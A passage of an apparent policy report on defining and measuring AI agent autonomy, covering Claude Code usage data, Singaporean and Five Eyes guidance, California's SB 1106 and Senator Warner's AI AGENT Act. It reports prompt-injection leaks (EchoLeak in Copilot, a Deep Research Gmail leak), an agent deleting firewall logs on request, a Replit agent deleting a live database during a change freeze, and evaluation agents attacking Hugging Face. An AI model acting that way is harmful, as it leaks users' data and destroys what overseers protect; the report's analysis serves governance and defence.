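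This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, so its ratings depend on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose the pass mark is 80 successful bookings out of 100, and an agent that cannot contact anyone completes 60. It would be rated below level 5 because its model is weak, even though nobody can intervene in its work.

The largest body of evidence comes from observing agents in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. The definition leaves out autonomy, which Anthropic instead measures among the systems that qualify. It used two samples from late 2025 and early 2026. One was 998,481 individual tool calls by customers' systems, which Anthropic couldn't link into sessions. The other came from Claude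 Code, its own coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, had a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also choosing to leave the agent alone for longer. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a model that did the same job in half the time would appear less autonomous.

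New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains that people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. It adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The agent also affected the figures, because it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

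In the sample of tool calls, a model classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It classified only 0.8% of calls as irreversible, but at that rate an agent that made 125 calls per job would take one irreversible action per job on average.

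Anthropic also had the model score the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores for groups of similar calls:

| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a computer system is healthy | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trading for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who ask | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

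Some of these actions may have been simulated. Even so, the scores limit how widely Mitchell and colleagues' claim applies. More autonomy may well make a given task riskier, but autonomy is a poor guide to how risky agents are when they do different tasks.

### Autonomy in government guidance

Singapore has built this distinction into its guidance for organisations that deploy agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published the current version, 1.5, of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and updated it on June 5. The framework says there is no agreed definition of agents, but describes them as usually having "some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" over several steps towards a user's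 goal.

IMDA then separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do with its tools and permissions, including whether it can write to a system or only read from it. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on the level of human involvement. Citing Feng and colleagues, IMDA lists four levels of involvement, in which a person approves every action, approves significant steps while working alongside the agent, approves only critical steps, or just observes.

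The separation is useful in risk assessment. IMDA lists the agent's permission to change data, and whether anyone can reverse the changes, among the factors that determine how bad a failure would be, and autonomy among those that determine how likely a failure is. A booking agent that follows a fixed procedure and one that uses its own judgement could make the same costly mistake, but the second is less predictable.

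The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, published its early thoughts on agents in January 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, the report isn't formal guidance. It suggests defining agentic AI as a system that combines large language models with other tools and is likely to be able to "plan, reason, take actions and learn". That definition sets no threshold of autonomy. The ICO treats autonomy as a cause of legal problems, because agents that automate more complex tasks will make more decisions about people automatically. It planned to consult during 2026 on new guidance about such decisions. It also found that the tools and data an organisation connects to an agent affect how data-protection law applies.

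*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives autonomy a more central role in defining agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with CISA, NSA and cybersecurity agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It says that agentic systems are "intended to operate without continuous human intervention", and distinguishes them from ordinary language-model systems by their autonomous action, long-term plans, goal-directed behaviour and ability to work on loosely specified objectives.

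The agencies recommend that organisations grant agents autonomy in stages, starting with limited access and withdrawing autonomy after failures. For now, they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

One of the agencies' examples shows why autonomy can't be the only concern. A company gives an agent permission to write anywhere on its computers so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The agent shows hardly any independence, since it does what a person told it to. The damage comes from its permissions, which the agencies say directly determine how much risk an agent can introduce.

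### One product, several levels

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that new sessions on most individual and team plans now start in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A third setting bypasses permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in it. Users can switch modes with a keystroke.

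| Claude Code's setting | User's role on Feng and colleagues' scale | Human involvement on IMDA's scale |
|---|---|---|
| User approves each action | Near operator | Approves every action |
| Automated check, with the user as a fallback | Approver | Approves critical steps |
| Checks bypassed | Near observer | Observes |

The model and the tools can be identical in all three rows. Even the last setting isn't quite level 5, because the user can still interrupt and give new instructions. All three settings have the same classification in Mitchell and colleagues' table, because the agent writes and runs code in each. Anthropic had already described autonomy as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped by the model, the user and the product's design.

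A single deployment can also contain several levels of autonomy, so one level would not describe it well. In one of IMDA's case studies, an agent handles internal IT requests at a company called Dayos. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a fix and carries it out once the employee confirms, with no engineer involved. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

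If a law defined an agent as a system that acts without human approval, a company could avoid the definition by changing a setting so that its product asked before every command, even if users paid little attention to the requests. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment in which it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid professional testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

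The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own code. But the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. Users were much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code showed them. A person who reviews one plan may therefore exercise more control than one who approves a hundred commands, even though approving commands is the more hands-on role.

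The experiment also shows a limitation of scales based on the user's role. Switching from manual approval to auto mode reduces the user's involvement and so raises the agent's level, but much of the control passes to an automated check, not to the agent. In a sample of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A higher level on the scale was therefore not associated with more harm in this sample, although people chose their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

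IMDA suggests checking whether people are really overseeing an agent by recording how often they reject or change its actions and how quickly they respond. Very fast responses and few rejections may mean that people are approving actions without reading them. A regulator could ask for those records, but they exist only once people are using the system, which is too late for a definition that a company has to apply before launch.

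### Who would certify a level, and for how long?

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" for agents. This body could be a government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

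A certificate would state the highest level at which the agent can operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate it. For example, Feng and colleagues say that adding a tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent might need approval. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard would also require renewal. Minor updates could go through a faster review.

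Certifying an agent at the highest level of autonomy it allows accounts for users who change their settings. But a coding agent with a bypass mode would then be rated near the top even in a company whose staff approve everything it does. Most products with such a mode would get the same certificate, so customers would learn little from it about their own situation.

The other difficulty is that an agent's tools can change often. In the earlier example of four days with a coding agent, the engineer connected the release system on Tuesday and disconnected it on Thursday. Under a strict reading of the renewal rule, she would have needed a new certificate for those two days. Feng and colleagues' proposal suits an agent that a developer sells as a fixed package better than one whose users add tools every week.

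Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise say that an agent's profile can shift when someone adds tools, memory or better reasoning, or deploys it differently, even if the underlying model stays the same. They want industry, safety researchers and governance bodies to develop shared tests of efficacy. Anthropic goes further, arguing that tests before release can't fully describe autonomy because part of it comes from how people use the product. It recommends monitoring after release and opposes rules that would make people approve every action. Anthropic has a stake in this because it would have to follow such rules, but its experiment supports its argument.

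The model's developer can't easily do all of that monitoring. Anthropic couldn't connect its customers' separate requests into sessions, or see whether a person reviewed the results later. The organisation that deploys the agent can see more, because it knows which settings its staff use and which tools they have connected. Both IMDA and the cybersecurity agencies make it responsible for reassessment. IMDA tells organisations to decide in advance which changes will trigger a review, and the agencies want continuous evaluation to determine when an agent gets more or less freedom. An outside certifier could still audit the deploying organisation's records.

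## How have laws and bills defined agents?

*The State of State AI* (2025), a review of AI legislation by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, listed unsettled definitions and agentic AI among the issues that state lawmakers would face in 2026. A California bill, SB 1106, would have defined "agentic artificial intelligence", but it failed. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a narrower definition, for agents that deal with large online platforms on a consumer's behalf, and his bill went to a committee. The laws that already apply to agents mostly use older or broader terms.

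### California's SB 1106

SB 1106 began as a bill about data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced it in February 2026 to make them process people's deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45. According to the history in CalMatters' *SB 1106* (2026), the Senate passed that version by 39 votes to 0 on May 19. On June 11, after the bill had reached the Assembly, Cabaldon replaced the entire text with one about agents. Committee papers still print the Senate's vote above the new text, although the senators had not voted on a definition of agents.

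The definition would have had little effect at first, and no company would have had a new duty. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which already analyses the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, would have had to cover agents in its recommendations. The definition would also have appeared in a law on disclosing training data, though no rule there used it. Cabaldon argued that lawmakers who can't distinguish agents from other AI may regulate some tools too heavily and others too lightly, so the aim was to have a term ready for later laws.

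The June text covered only "stochastic" AI, and only if it was capable of all three of these things:

- working towards multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them down or delegating them as it went along, which could include changing its behaviour because of results and not because the user had agreed
- carrying out actions, running code externally, using external tools, making purchases, or getting into accounts that need a login
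- leaving the network or the "shell" of the AI system or its user (a shell is the command-line program through which someone gives a computer orders)

This wording combines all three families of definition. Breaking down objectives and adjusting without consent concern goals and autonomy. Carrying out actions is close to an effects test, although using an external tool may only involve reading a web page. Leaving the network concerns how far a system can reach, regardless of what it does there.

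The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, supported the bill on the condition that the definition be changed. *SB 1106* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a July 1 hearing, quotes the group's three criticisms.

CAIDP objected first to "stochastic", which means that chance affects the system's output. Language models usually pick each next word at random from a set of likely candidates. CAIDP pointed out that the term describes the design of today's language models but leaves out other agents, including some that companies already sell. A regulator would also have to establish how stochastic a product was before enforcing anything. Avoiding the definition may be even easier than CAIDP suggests, because developers can set a language model to always choose the most likely word. That removes most of the randomness but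 makes an agent no less dangerous, since a booking agent with that setting could still buy the wrong ticket.

CAIDP also objected that the definition required all three abilities. An agent that carried out tasks by itself and used outside services would fall outside the definition if it couldn't also leave the network independently. For example, an agent that reorders drugs and reschedules operations entirely inside a hospital's internal network has the first two abilities but arguably not the third. Keeping the agent inside the network is good security practice and reduces the risk of a leak, but the agent could still harm a patient by cancelling an operation.

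CAIDP's remaining complaint was that the specific tests of network egress, purchases and logins were either too narrow or likely to become outdated as companies found new uses for agents.

### Should a definition say what a system does?

The committee's staff agreed with CAIDP that the June definition was "neither simple nor broad". They argued that an umbrella term has to be simple because a company's duties and liability can depend on whether its product fits, and nobody should have to answer technical questions about design to determine that. They said it also has to be broad because systems with different designs can raise the same concerns. Since designs change quickly, they wanted the definition to depend on "what a system does, rather than how it does it" so that it would last.

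They also argued on practical grounds that it is easier for a later law to narrow a broad term, for example by defining a "covered AI system" for its own purposes, than to widen a narrow one. California's definition of "artificial intelligence" took effect at the start of 2025, and eighteen months later it appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes.

That figure is as much a reason to define the term cautiously as to define it broadly, because a mistake in a term that 13 laws borrow becomes a mistake in all 13. The argument that later laws can narrow the term also holds only if the drafters of each one remember to do so.

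"What a system does" is ambiguous too, because it can mean what the system changes in the world or how it behaves along the way. The staff's suggested wording is closer to the second meaning. Drawing on the OECD's descriptions of agents, they proposed covering any AI system made up of one or more agents that can break down tasks, adapt when conditions change, and select, direct or execute actions in pursuit of complex objectives, whether autonomously or "semi-autonomously". But breaking down a task is arguably part of how a system works. A traveller can see that an agent has bought a ticket, but not whether it first divided the job into searching, comparing and paying.

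Some of the staff's choices are still improvements, such as "semi-autonomously", which keeps an agent in scope when it stops to ask for approval. A company therefore couldn't avoid the definition by adding a confirmation button. "Select" is more doubtful, because it might cover a system that picks an action and leaves a person to carry it out. The wording is also circular, since it defines agentic AI in terms of "agents" without defining that term.

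CAIDP's replacement is circular in the same way and has a worse gap. It applies to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", so it leaves out a single booking agent, as the OECD's description of agentic AI does. CAIDP had criticised the June text for requiring three abilities at once, and its replacement lists three functions joined by "or". Any one of them would be enough, including pursuing abstract objectives without any power to act on them.

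| Wording | Only stochastic AI? | Can a single agent qualify? | Must it break up or delegate tasks? | Must it be able to carry out actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and to leave its network or shell |
| CAIDP | No | No | No | No |
| Committee staff | No | Yes | Yes | No, selecting them is enough |
| July text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The July text and its unfinished phrase

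The committee adopted none of these suggestions. Cabaldon supplied a new definition instead, and the members approved the amended bill 12 to 0. Under the new definition, a system would have to meet two conditions. First, it can pursue multistep or abstract goals by independently dividing or delegating them, and it adjusts its behaviour to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". Second, it "can act in the world". The definition's examples of acting are running code, using outside tools, buying things and logging in to accounts, and the list ends with the words "or operating outside its own".

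The sentence ends at "its own," with no noun after it. The June text had referred to the system's network or shell, so the missing words were probably something similar. The mistake was already in the committee's analysis, and GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), which reproduces the official record, shows it in the amended bill of July 2. The bill would have put the mistake into three sections of California law. It might have had little practical effect, because the phrase ends a list of examples and a system could act in the world in other ways. But a judge would still have had to guess what the phrase meant, in a definition that the committee wanted to keep simple.

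The new text removed "stochastic" and no longer required leaving the network, which presumably became one of the examples. A later analysis by the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which CalMatters reprints, presents these changes as an answer to the earlier concerns. CAIDP still wanted further changes in August. A system still had to divide goals, adjust to results and act in the world to meet the definition, because the text joins these conditions with "and".

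The examples make "act in the world" much broader than the effects test it resembles, because using an external tool and logging in to an account can both be actions that only read information. The research assistant that runs forty web searches would probably be agentic AI under the July text, although NIST's January request left it out.

Because the definition uses the word "can", a coding agent whose user approves every command could still meet it if the product also has a setting that lets the agent adjust its behaviour without consent. To take its product out of the definition, a company would have to remove that setting, not just change the default.

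### Neither in nor out

Both versions of SB 1106 ended with an exclusion. The July version excluded any system that acts only on the user's "direct prompts and instructions" and also "lacks network egress or shell access". A system that doesn't qualify for the exclusion must still fit the main definition to count as agentic AI, so the bill doesn't clearly classify some systems.

| System | Does it fit the main definition? | Does the exclusion remove it? | Result |
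|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a laptop with no connection | No | Yes | Out |
| Coding agent told to fix a bug, with a command line and internet access | Yes | No | In |
| Research assistant that plans and runs forty web searches | Probably | No | Probably in |
| Online chatbot that runs one web search per question | Doubtful | No | Unclear |
| Booking agent built to ask before every step | Doubtful | No | Unclear |
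| Assistant with a command line but no network, which follows one instruction at a time | Doubtful | Depends on the meaning of "or" | Unclear |

The online chatbot can send a search query to another network, so it has egress and doesn't qualify for the exclusion. It also uses an external tool. Whether it is agentic AI depends on whether turning a question into one search counts as breaking a goal into tasks. Even a chatbot without search may not qualify for the exclusion if it runs in a data centre, because it sends each answer to the user over a network. Cabaldon surely didn't mean that kind of traffic, but the text doesn't rule it out because it doesn't define "network egress".

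The booking agent built to ask before every step can act in the world because it can pay. Its developer would argue that it fails the main definition because it always waits for consent. A regulator could answer that when a flight is full, the agent revises its search by itself and asks only afterwards. The text doesn't define how much adjusting is enough.

The exclusion's wording is ambiguous for the assistant with a command line. "Lacks network egress or shell access" most naturally means that a system has neither, but it could also mean that the system is missing at least one. On the second reading, an assistant able to erase a whole disk would qualify for the exclusion because it has no internet connection. The wording "lacks both" would have avoided this ambiguity.

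The phrase "direct prompts" is also unclear, because nearly every agent starts with a prompt from the user. If a programmer types "fix this bug" and the agent then takes 200 steps, someone could say that all 200 are a response to the prompt. The clause makes sense only if "direct" means that each action responds to a separate instruction. In that case, the clause is a test of autonomy, which Cabaldon could have stated more plainly.

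### How the bill ended

The July amendments also applied the definition to an inventory that California's Department of Technology keeps of high-risk automated decision systems in state government. These systems help make decisions with serious consequences in fields such as housing, credit and health care. The bill would have added agentic AI to the inventory, apparently regardless of risk, so even an agent that reserved meeting rooms for a state office would have been listed.

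That is over-inclusive, but adding an extra line to an inventory takes little work, so it matters less than it would for a duty to get human approval. A gap in the same amendment could have mattered more. The inventory must describe the personal data that decision systems use. The drafters extended the entries on decisions, research and safeguards to agents, but not the entry on personal data, so the state would have had to list its agents but not record what personal data they used.

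The Appropriations Committee's staff estimated that SB 1106 would cost $350,000 a year, for one contractor to advise the Office of Emergency Services on agents. They doubted that the office needed a permanent contract, because the bill required no new report. The committee put the bill on its suspense file, a list of bills with significant costs that it decides on together. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records the result as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. Nobody had registered opposition.

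SB 1106 never reached the governor, whose deadline for signing bills passed on September 30. That date closed the session's business, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Bills don't carry over from one two-year session to the next, so another attempt would need a new bill. When the Appropriations staff wrote their analysis in early August, no state or federal statute defined agentic AI, and CAIDP had expected SB 1106 to be the first to do so.

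### Authorisation instead of effects

Warner's bill is instead meant to help consumers use independent agents on the largest online services and to stop those services from blocking them. Its full title is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. Warner released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026. U.S. Senate records show that he introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21 and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

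The U.S. Senate's June 2026 draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent "expressly authorized by a user to interact with a large online platform provider" on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A large online platform is one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year.

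This definition leaves out effects, goals and autonomy. An agent that only compares prices and one that spends the user's money both qualify if the user has authorised them. The definition doesn't require AI either. A simple script that checks a price each night could arguably be a custodial user agent if a user formally authorised it, depending on what "software-based agent" means, which the draft doesn't define.

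The choice suits the bill's purpose because a platform deciding whether to admit a program can check for a valid authorisation much more easily than it can work out the program's goals. Including agents that only read also makes sense here. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour, which changes nothing on the site but costs the platform money. The draft lets platforms charge reasonable fees for such traffic.

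Substantial duties follow from being a custodial user agent. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) explains that software with access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", which means putting the user's interests first, as a trustee would. Under the draft, the agent must:

- protect the privacy and security of the user's data
- not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations
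- use the data only for the services the user has delegated, and never for advertising, profiling or sale
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
- not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user has specifically agreed and the other agent is under the same duties

Users can't waive these duties. The agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before the agent uses a platform's interface. Independent bodies may certify agents, and a certified agent is presumed to comply unless the FTC shows otherwise. When setting fines, the FTC must count each affected user as a separate violation. Providers include people who run an agent only for themselves, so a hobbyist with a homemade shopping agent would also have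 to register.

The draft places most of these duties on the agent, which is odd because software can't be fined. It requires the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance, and holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. It is less clear whether the provider is responsible for a single bad purchase. One clause would let the FTC remove a provider from the register if its agent "has violated" the duties, which could mean once, while another attributes violations to the provider only when there is a pattern.

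### What the custodial definition leaves out

The definition requires proper authorisation, so it excludes agents that never had it. If a user gives an agent her shopping password without documenting its access or limiting the scope, the agent isn't a custodial user agent, and the duties of loyalty and care don't apply to it. The definition is therefore most likely to exclude the worst-run agents. The bill relies on an incentive to bring them under the definition, since only registered agents gain a right of access to the platforms.

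That incentive is weak if an agent can access the platform another way. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that S. 5051 contemplates a separate access route for agents and doesn't address an agent that takes control of the user's own browser and acts as the user. To the platform, such an agent may look like an ordinary customer, so its provider would have little reason to register.

The bill's duties for custodial user agents also wouldn't have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, and no consumer had authorised them to deal with a platform. Warner cited the attack when he introduced the bill, on the day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. The bill's rules might still help a platform tell registered agents from intruders. A separate bill in the same rollout, on testing advanced models before release,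 is closer to what went wrong.

The definition excludes coding agents and a company's internal agents unless they deal with a large platform for a user. It also excludes agents that shop only on smaller sites. An airline with fewer than 50 million US customers in every month of the past year could keep a ban like United's.

Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't determine when an agent legally binds its user, or who pays when an authenticated agent does something the user didn't authorise. If a traveller asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than she expected, the loss could fall on the hotel, the platform, the agent's provider or the traveller. The June draft only directs the FTC to set up a working group to develop proposals on harms to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

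The hotel example also shows how hard it is to enforce loyalty. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Ellen Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, separates disloyalty from error. She observes that consumers weigh price against quality, status and ethics, often inconsistently, and that an agent may have to infer what they want. A plausible wrong guess can look just like an agent favouring its own provider. The records that the bill requires would show what the agent did, such as choosing the $600 hotel, but Goodman doubts that current technology can reliably explain why. The records alone would not show that the agent chose the hotel because of a commission.

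The draft is clearly meant to cover platforms' own assistants, since it has a clause on agents that platforms provide. Goodman reads it as requiring Amazon to make its Alexa assistant serve the shopper's interests when the shopper chooses it as her agent. But the definition requires the user's express authorisation. If an assistant built into a shopping app makes suggestions without having been appointed, the platform could argue that it isn't a custodial user agent. Goodman adds that the draft deals only with commerce, which leaves a platform free to favour itself in other decisions, such as which communications to promote.

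### The "electronic agent" of 1999

American law has defined software agents since 1999, when California adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The act also answers part of the question about binding the user. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, completed it that year so that contracts wouldn't fail merely because they were electronic. Nearly every other state followed California, and a federal law of 2000 uses almost the same definition.

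The model act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records or performances, "without review or action by an individual". This autonomy-based definition has a single threshold and doesn't require AI, a goal or the power to choose among actions. An ordinary web shop's checkout program is an electronic agent because it accepts orders without anyone at the shop reviewing them.

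Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. If a traveller's agent buys a ticket from an airline's sales program while she is asleep, the contract isn't void just because nobody on either side reviewed it. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract, for instance when the person clicks a button knowing that it will complete a purchase.

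The drafters could make this definition very broad because it placed almost no burden on the people it covered. Being an electronic agent mainly means that a contract made through it can be valid. The definition covers vending machines, and nobody objects to their sales being valid. It would not work as a trigger for safety duties, because those duties would then apply to vending machines too.

They also considered machines that learn. Their official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, and assume it works within its programming. But they add that AI might one day allow such programs to act autonomously, not just automatically, and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

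The act's rule on mistakes suits web shops better than modern agents. A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 shirts instead of 10, can sometimes cancel if the program gave no chance to correct it. The person must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. The rule doesn't cover a traveller whose own agent misinterprets her request and books the wrong week. Davis Wright Tremaine's view that existing rules offer only partial analogies seems right here.

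### Laws that do without a definition

The European Commission treats agents as "AI systems" under the AI Act rather than as a separate category. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments".

As an effects test, the last phrase hardly separates agents from other AI, because "influence" is a much weaker word than "change" and almost every useful output can influence something. A program's forecast of high winds can influence whether a ferry sails, even though the program has no connection to the ferry, and a chatbot's answer can influence what a customer buys. The requirement to infer narrows the definition more. According to the Act's preamble, the definition shouldn't cover systems that only execute rules set by people,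 which excludes the thermostat and the nightly script.

California's general definition of AI has the same structure. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also defines an AI system by outputs that influence real or virtual environments. The version the National Assembly passed in December 2024 separately defines generative AI and "high-impact" AI, but does not define agents.

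The EU's heavier duties depend on what a system is for, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it is an agent or a plain statistical model. If a company uses a general office agent for a high-risk purpose that its provider hadn't intended, the company can take on the provider's legal duties, as it could with a product that isn't an agent.

Agents make the question of purpose harder. A manager might ask an agent to "sort out interviews for the sales job". The agent reads the applications, sets aside those without a degree, checks the others against the office calendar and sends invitations. No single step is labelled a "recruitment decision", but together the steps determine who gets an interview. A provider might describe each step as preparatory, since the Act exempts some preparatory tasks. It makes more sense to assess the whole sequence, because rejected applicants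 are affected by its result, not by any one step.

The approach also misses harms outside the listed fields. The California committee's analysis describes a 2025 case in which an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, erasing records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Cleaning up code isn't a high-risk use on the EU's list, no matter how much the agent can delete. An effects-based rule would have applied to that agent before the accident.

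California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, limits the defences available to people who are sued because AI they developed, modified or used allegedly caused harm. They can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law uses California's general definition of AI, so the court doesn't have to decide whether the system was an agent or how autonomous it was.

Without AB 316, a company could have sold an agent on its ability to work unsupervised and then blamed the agent's independence when something went wrong. The rule bars that argument for simple recommendation tools and fully unsupervised agents alike.

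Under AB 316, defendants can still argue against some or all of their liability by claiming that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. In a case like the deleted database, the coding company could say that the customer should have kept a backup or given the agent narrower permissions. AB 316 applies only once someone has suffered harm and gone to court, so a company can't use it to determine in advance which systems need logs, limits or a person's approval.

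## Is a system that only reads and retrieves an agent?

NIST's January request left out a research assistant that plans and runs forty web searches, while California's July text would probably have covered it. Such systems are hard to classify because they can work independently for a long time and seem to change nothing. Four examples show where the definitions diverge:

- A manuals chatbot searches a company's product manuals for every question and passes the best matches to a language model. The search is a fixed step that the model doesn't control.
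- A search chatbot lets the model decide whether to search the web and what to type.
- A research system browses for an hour, following links from page to page, and then writes a report.
- An inbox assistant reads a user's email and files through an account that can't send or delete anything. It can also look things up on the web.

| System | Effects-based definition | Goal-based definition | Autonomy-based definition |
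|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals chatbot | Not an agent | Doubtful | Bottom of the scale |
| Search chatbot | Not an agent | Agent | Low to middle |
| Research system | Depends on whether it can submit forms | Agent | Near the top |
| Inbox assistant | Not an agent | Agent | Depends on how long it works alone |

Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, the search chatbot is probably the simplest of these systems that qualifies as an agent. If someone told the model that the search engine now held only French pages, it would presumably search in French, because it chooses search terms for the results they will bring. The manuals chatbot doesn't qualify, because it would run the same search regardless of the results. The ISO/IEC wording is looser and might include even the manuals chatbot, which reacts to a question and arguably has the goal of answering it.

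Autonomy increases gradually. In Mitchell and colleagues' table, the manuals chatbot is a simple processor, while a system whose model decides how many searches to run counts as a multi-step agent. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a system that works alone and returns a finished report is at the highest level. The research system can therefore rank near the top of an autonomy scale and fail an effects test altogether.

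An effects-based definition counts a system as an agent only if it can write to external state. Letting a read-only system read a private inbox instead of public web pages doesn't change its classification under any of the three definitions, although for most users that is probably the change that matters most.

Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) suggest a different boundary in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a response to NIST from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They describe a pure chatbot as one with no tools, memory or external interactions, whose inputs all come from people. In a footnote, they concede that some chatbots use tools such as online search, but add that this "potentially crosses the boundary between chatbots and agents". They worry that every new source of input may be hostile. A web page is much more likely than a user's typed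 question to contain an attacker's instructions.

This boundary depends on what enters a system rather than what the system changes. Taken strictly, it would make almost every popular chatbot an agent, since most can now search the web. It would also be a poor guide to a system's exposure to attack in some cases. If the manuals chatbot's collection included customer emails, an attacker could plant instructions in them even though the model never chose to search.

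For Hayum and colleagues, a system that only reads can still be an agent. They write that "an agent that can only read data" poses fundamentally different risks from one that can modify systems.

### How reading can have effects

Requesting a web page also sends information. The address can contain text, such as a search term, and whoever runs the server can see it. If a system puts private text into an address, it reveals that text to the site's owner, even if the HTTP standard classifies the request as safe.

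In 2025 the security group Aim Labs found a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), an email from an outsider could make Copilot leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

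This leak didn't require Copilot to have permission to alter anything. Copilot read some material and produced an answer, and the software around it sent out the request that carried the data. A list of its write permissions would not have revealed the danger. An earlier leak in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, did require the user to click a link, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

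Longer research tasks have the same weakness. Researchers demonstrated a related leak in ChatGPT Deep Research when it had access to a user's Gmail account, and the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the outgoing request came from the service's computers, not the user's. So the user's employer might have no record of it.

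Some pages change something when a program opens them, although the HTTP standard requires site owners to prevent this. The problem is worse with email, where opening a link may confirm a subscription, accept an invitation or use up a single-use link. If the inbox assistant opens a message about a hospital appointment before the patient does, the mail program may mark it as read, and the patient may miss it.

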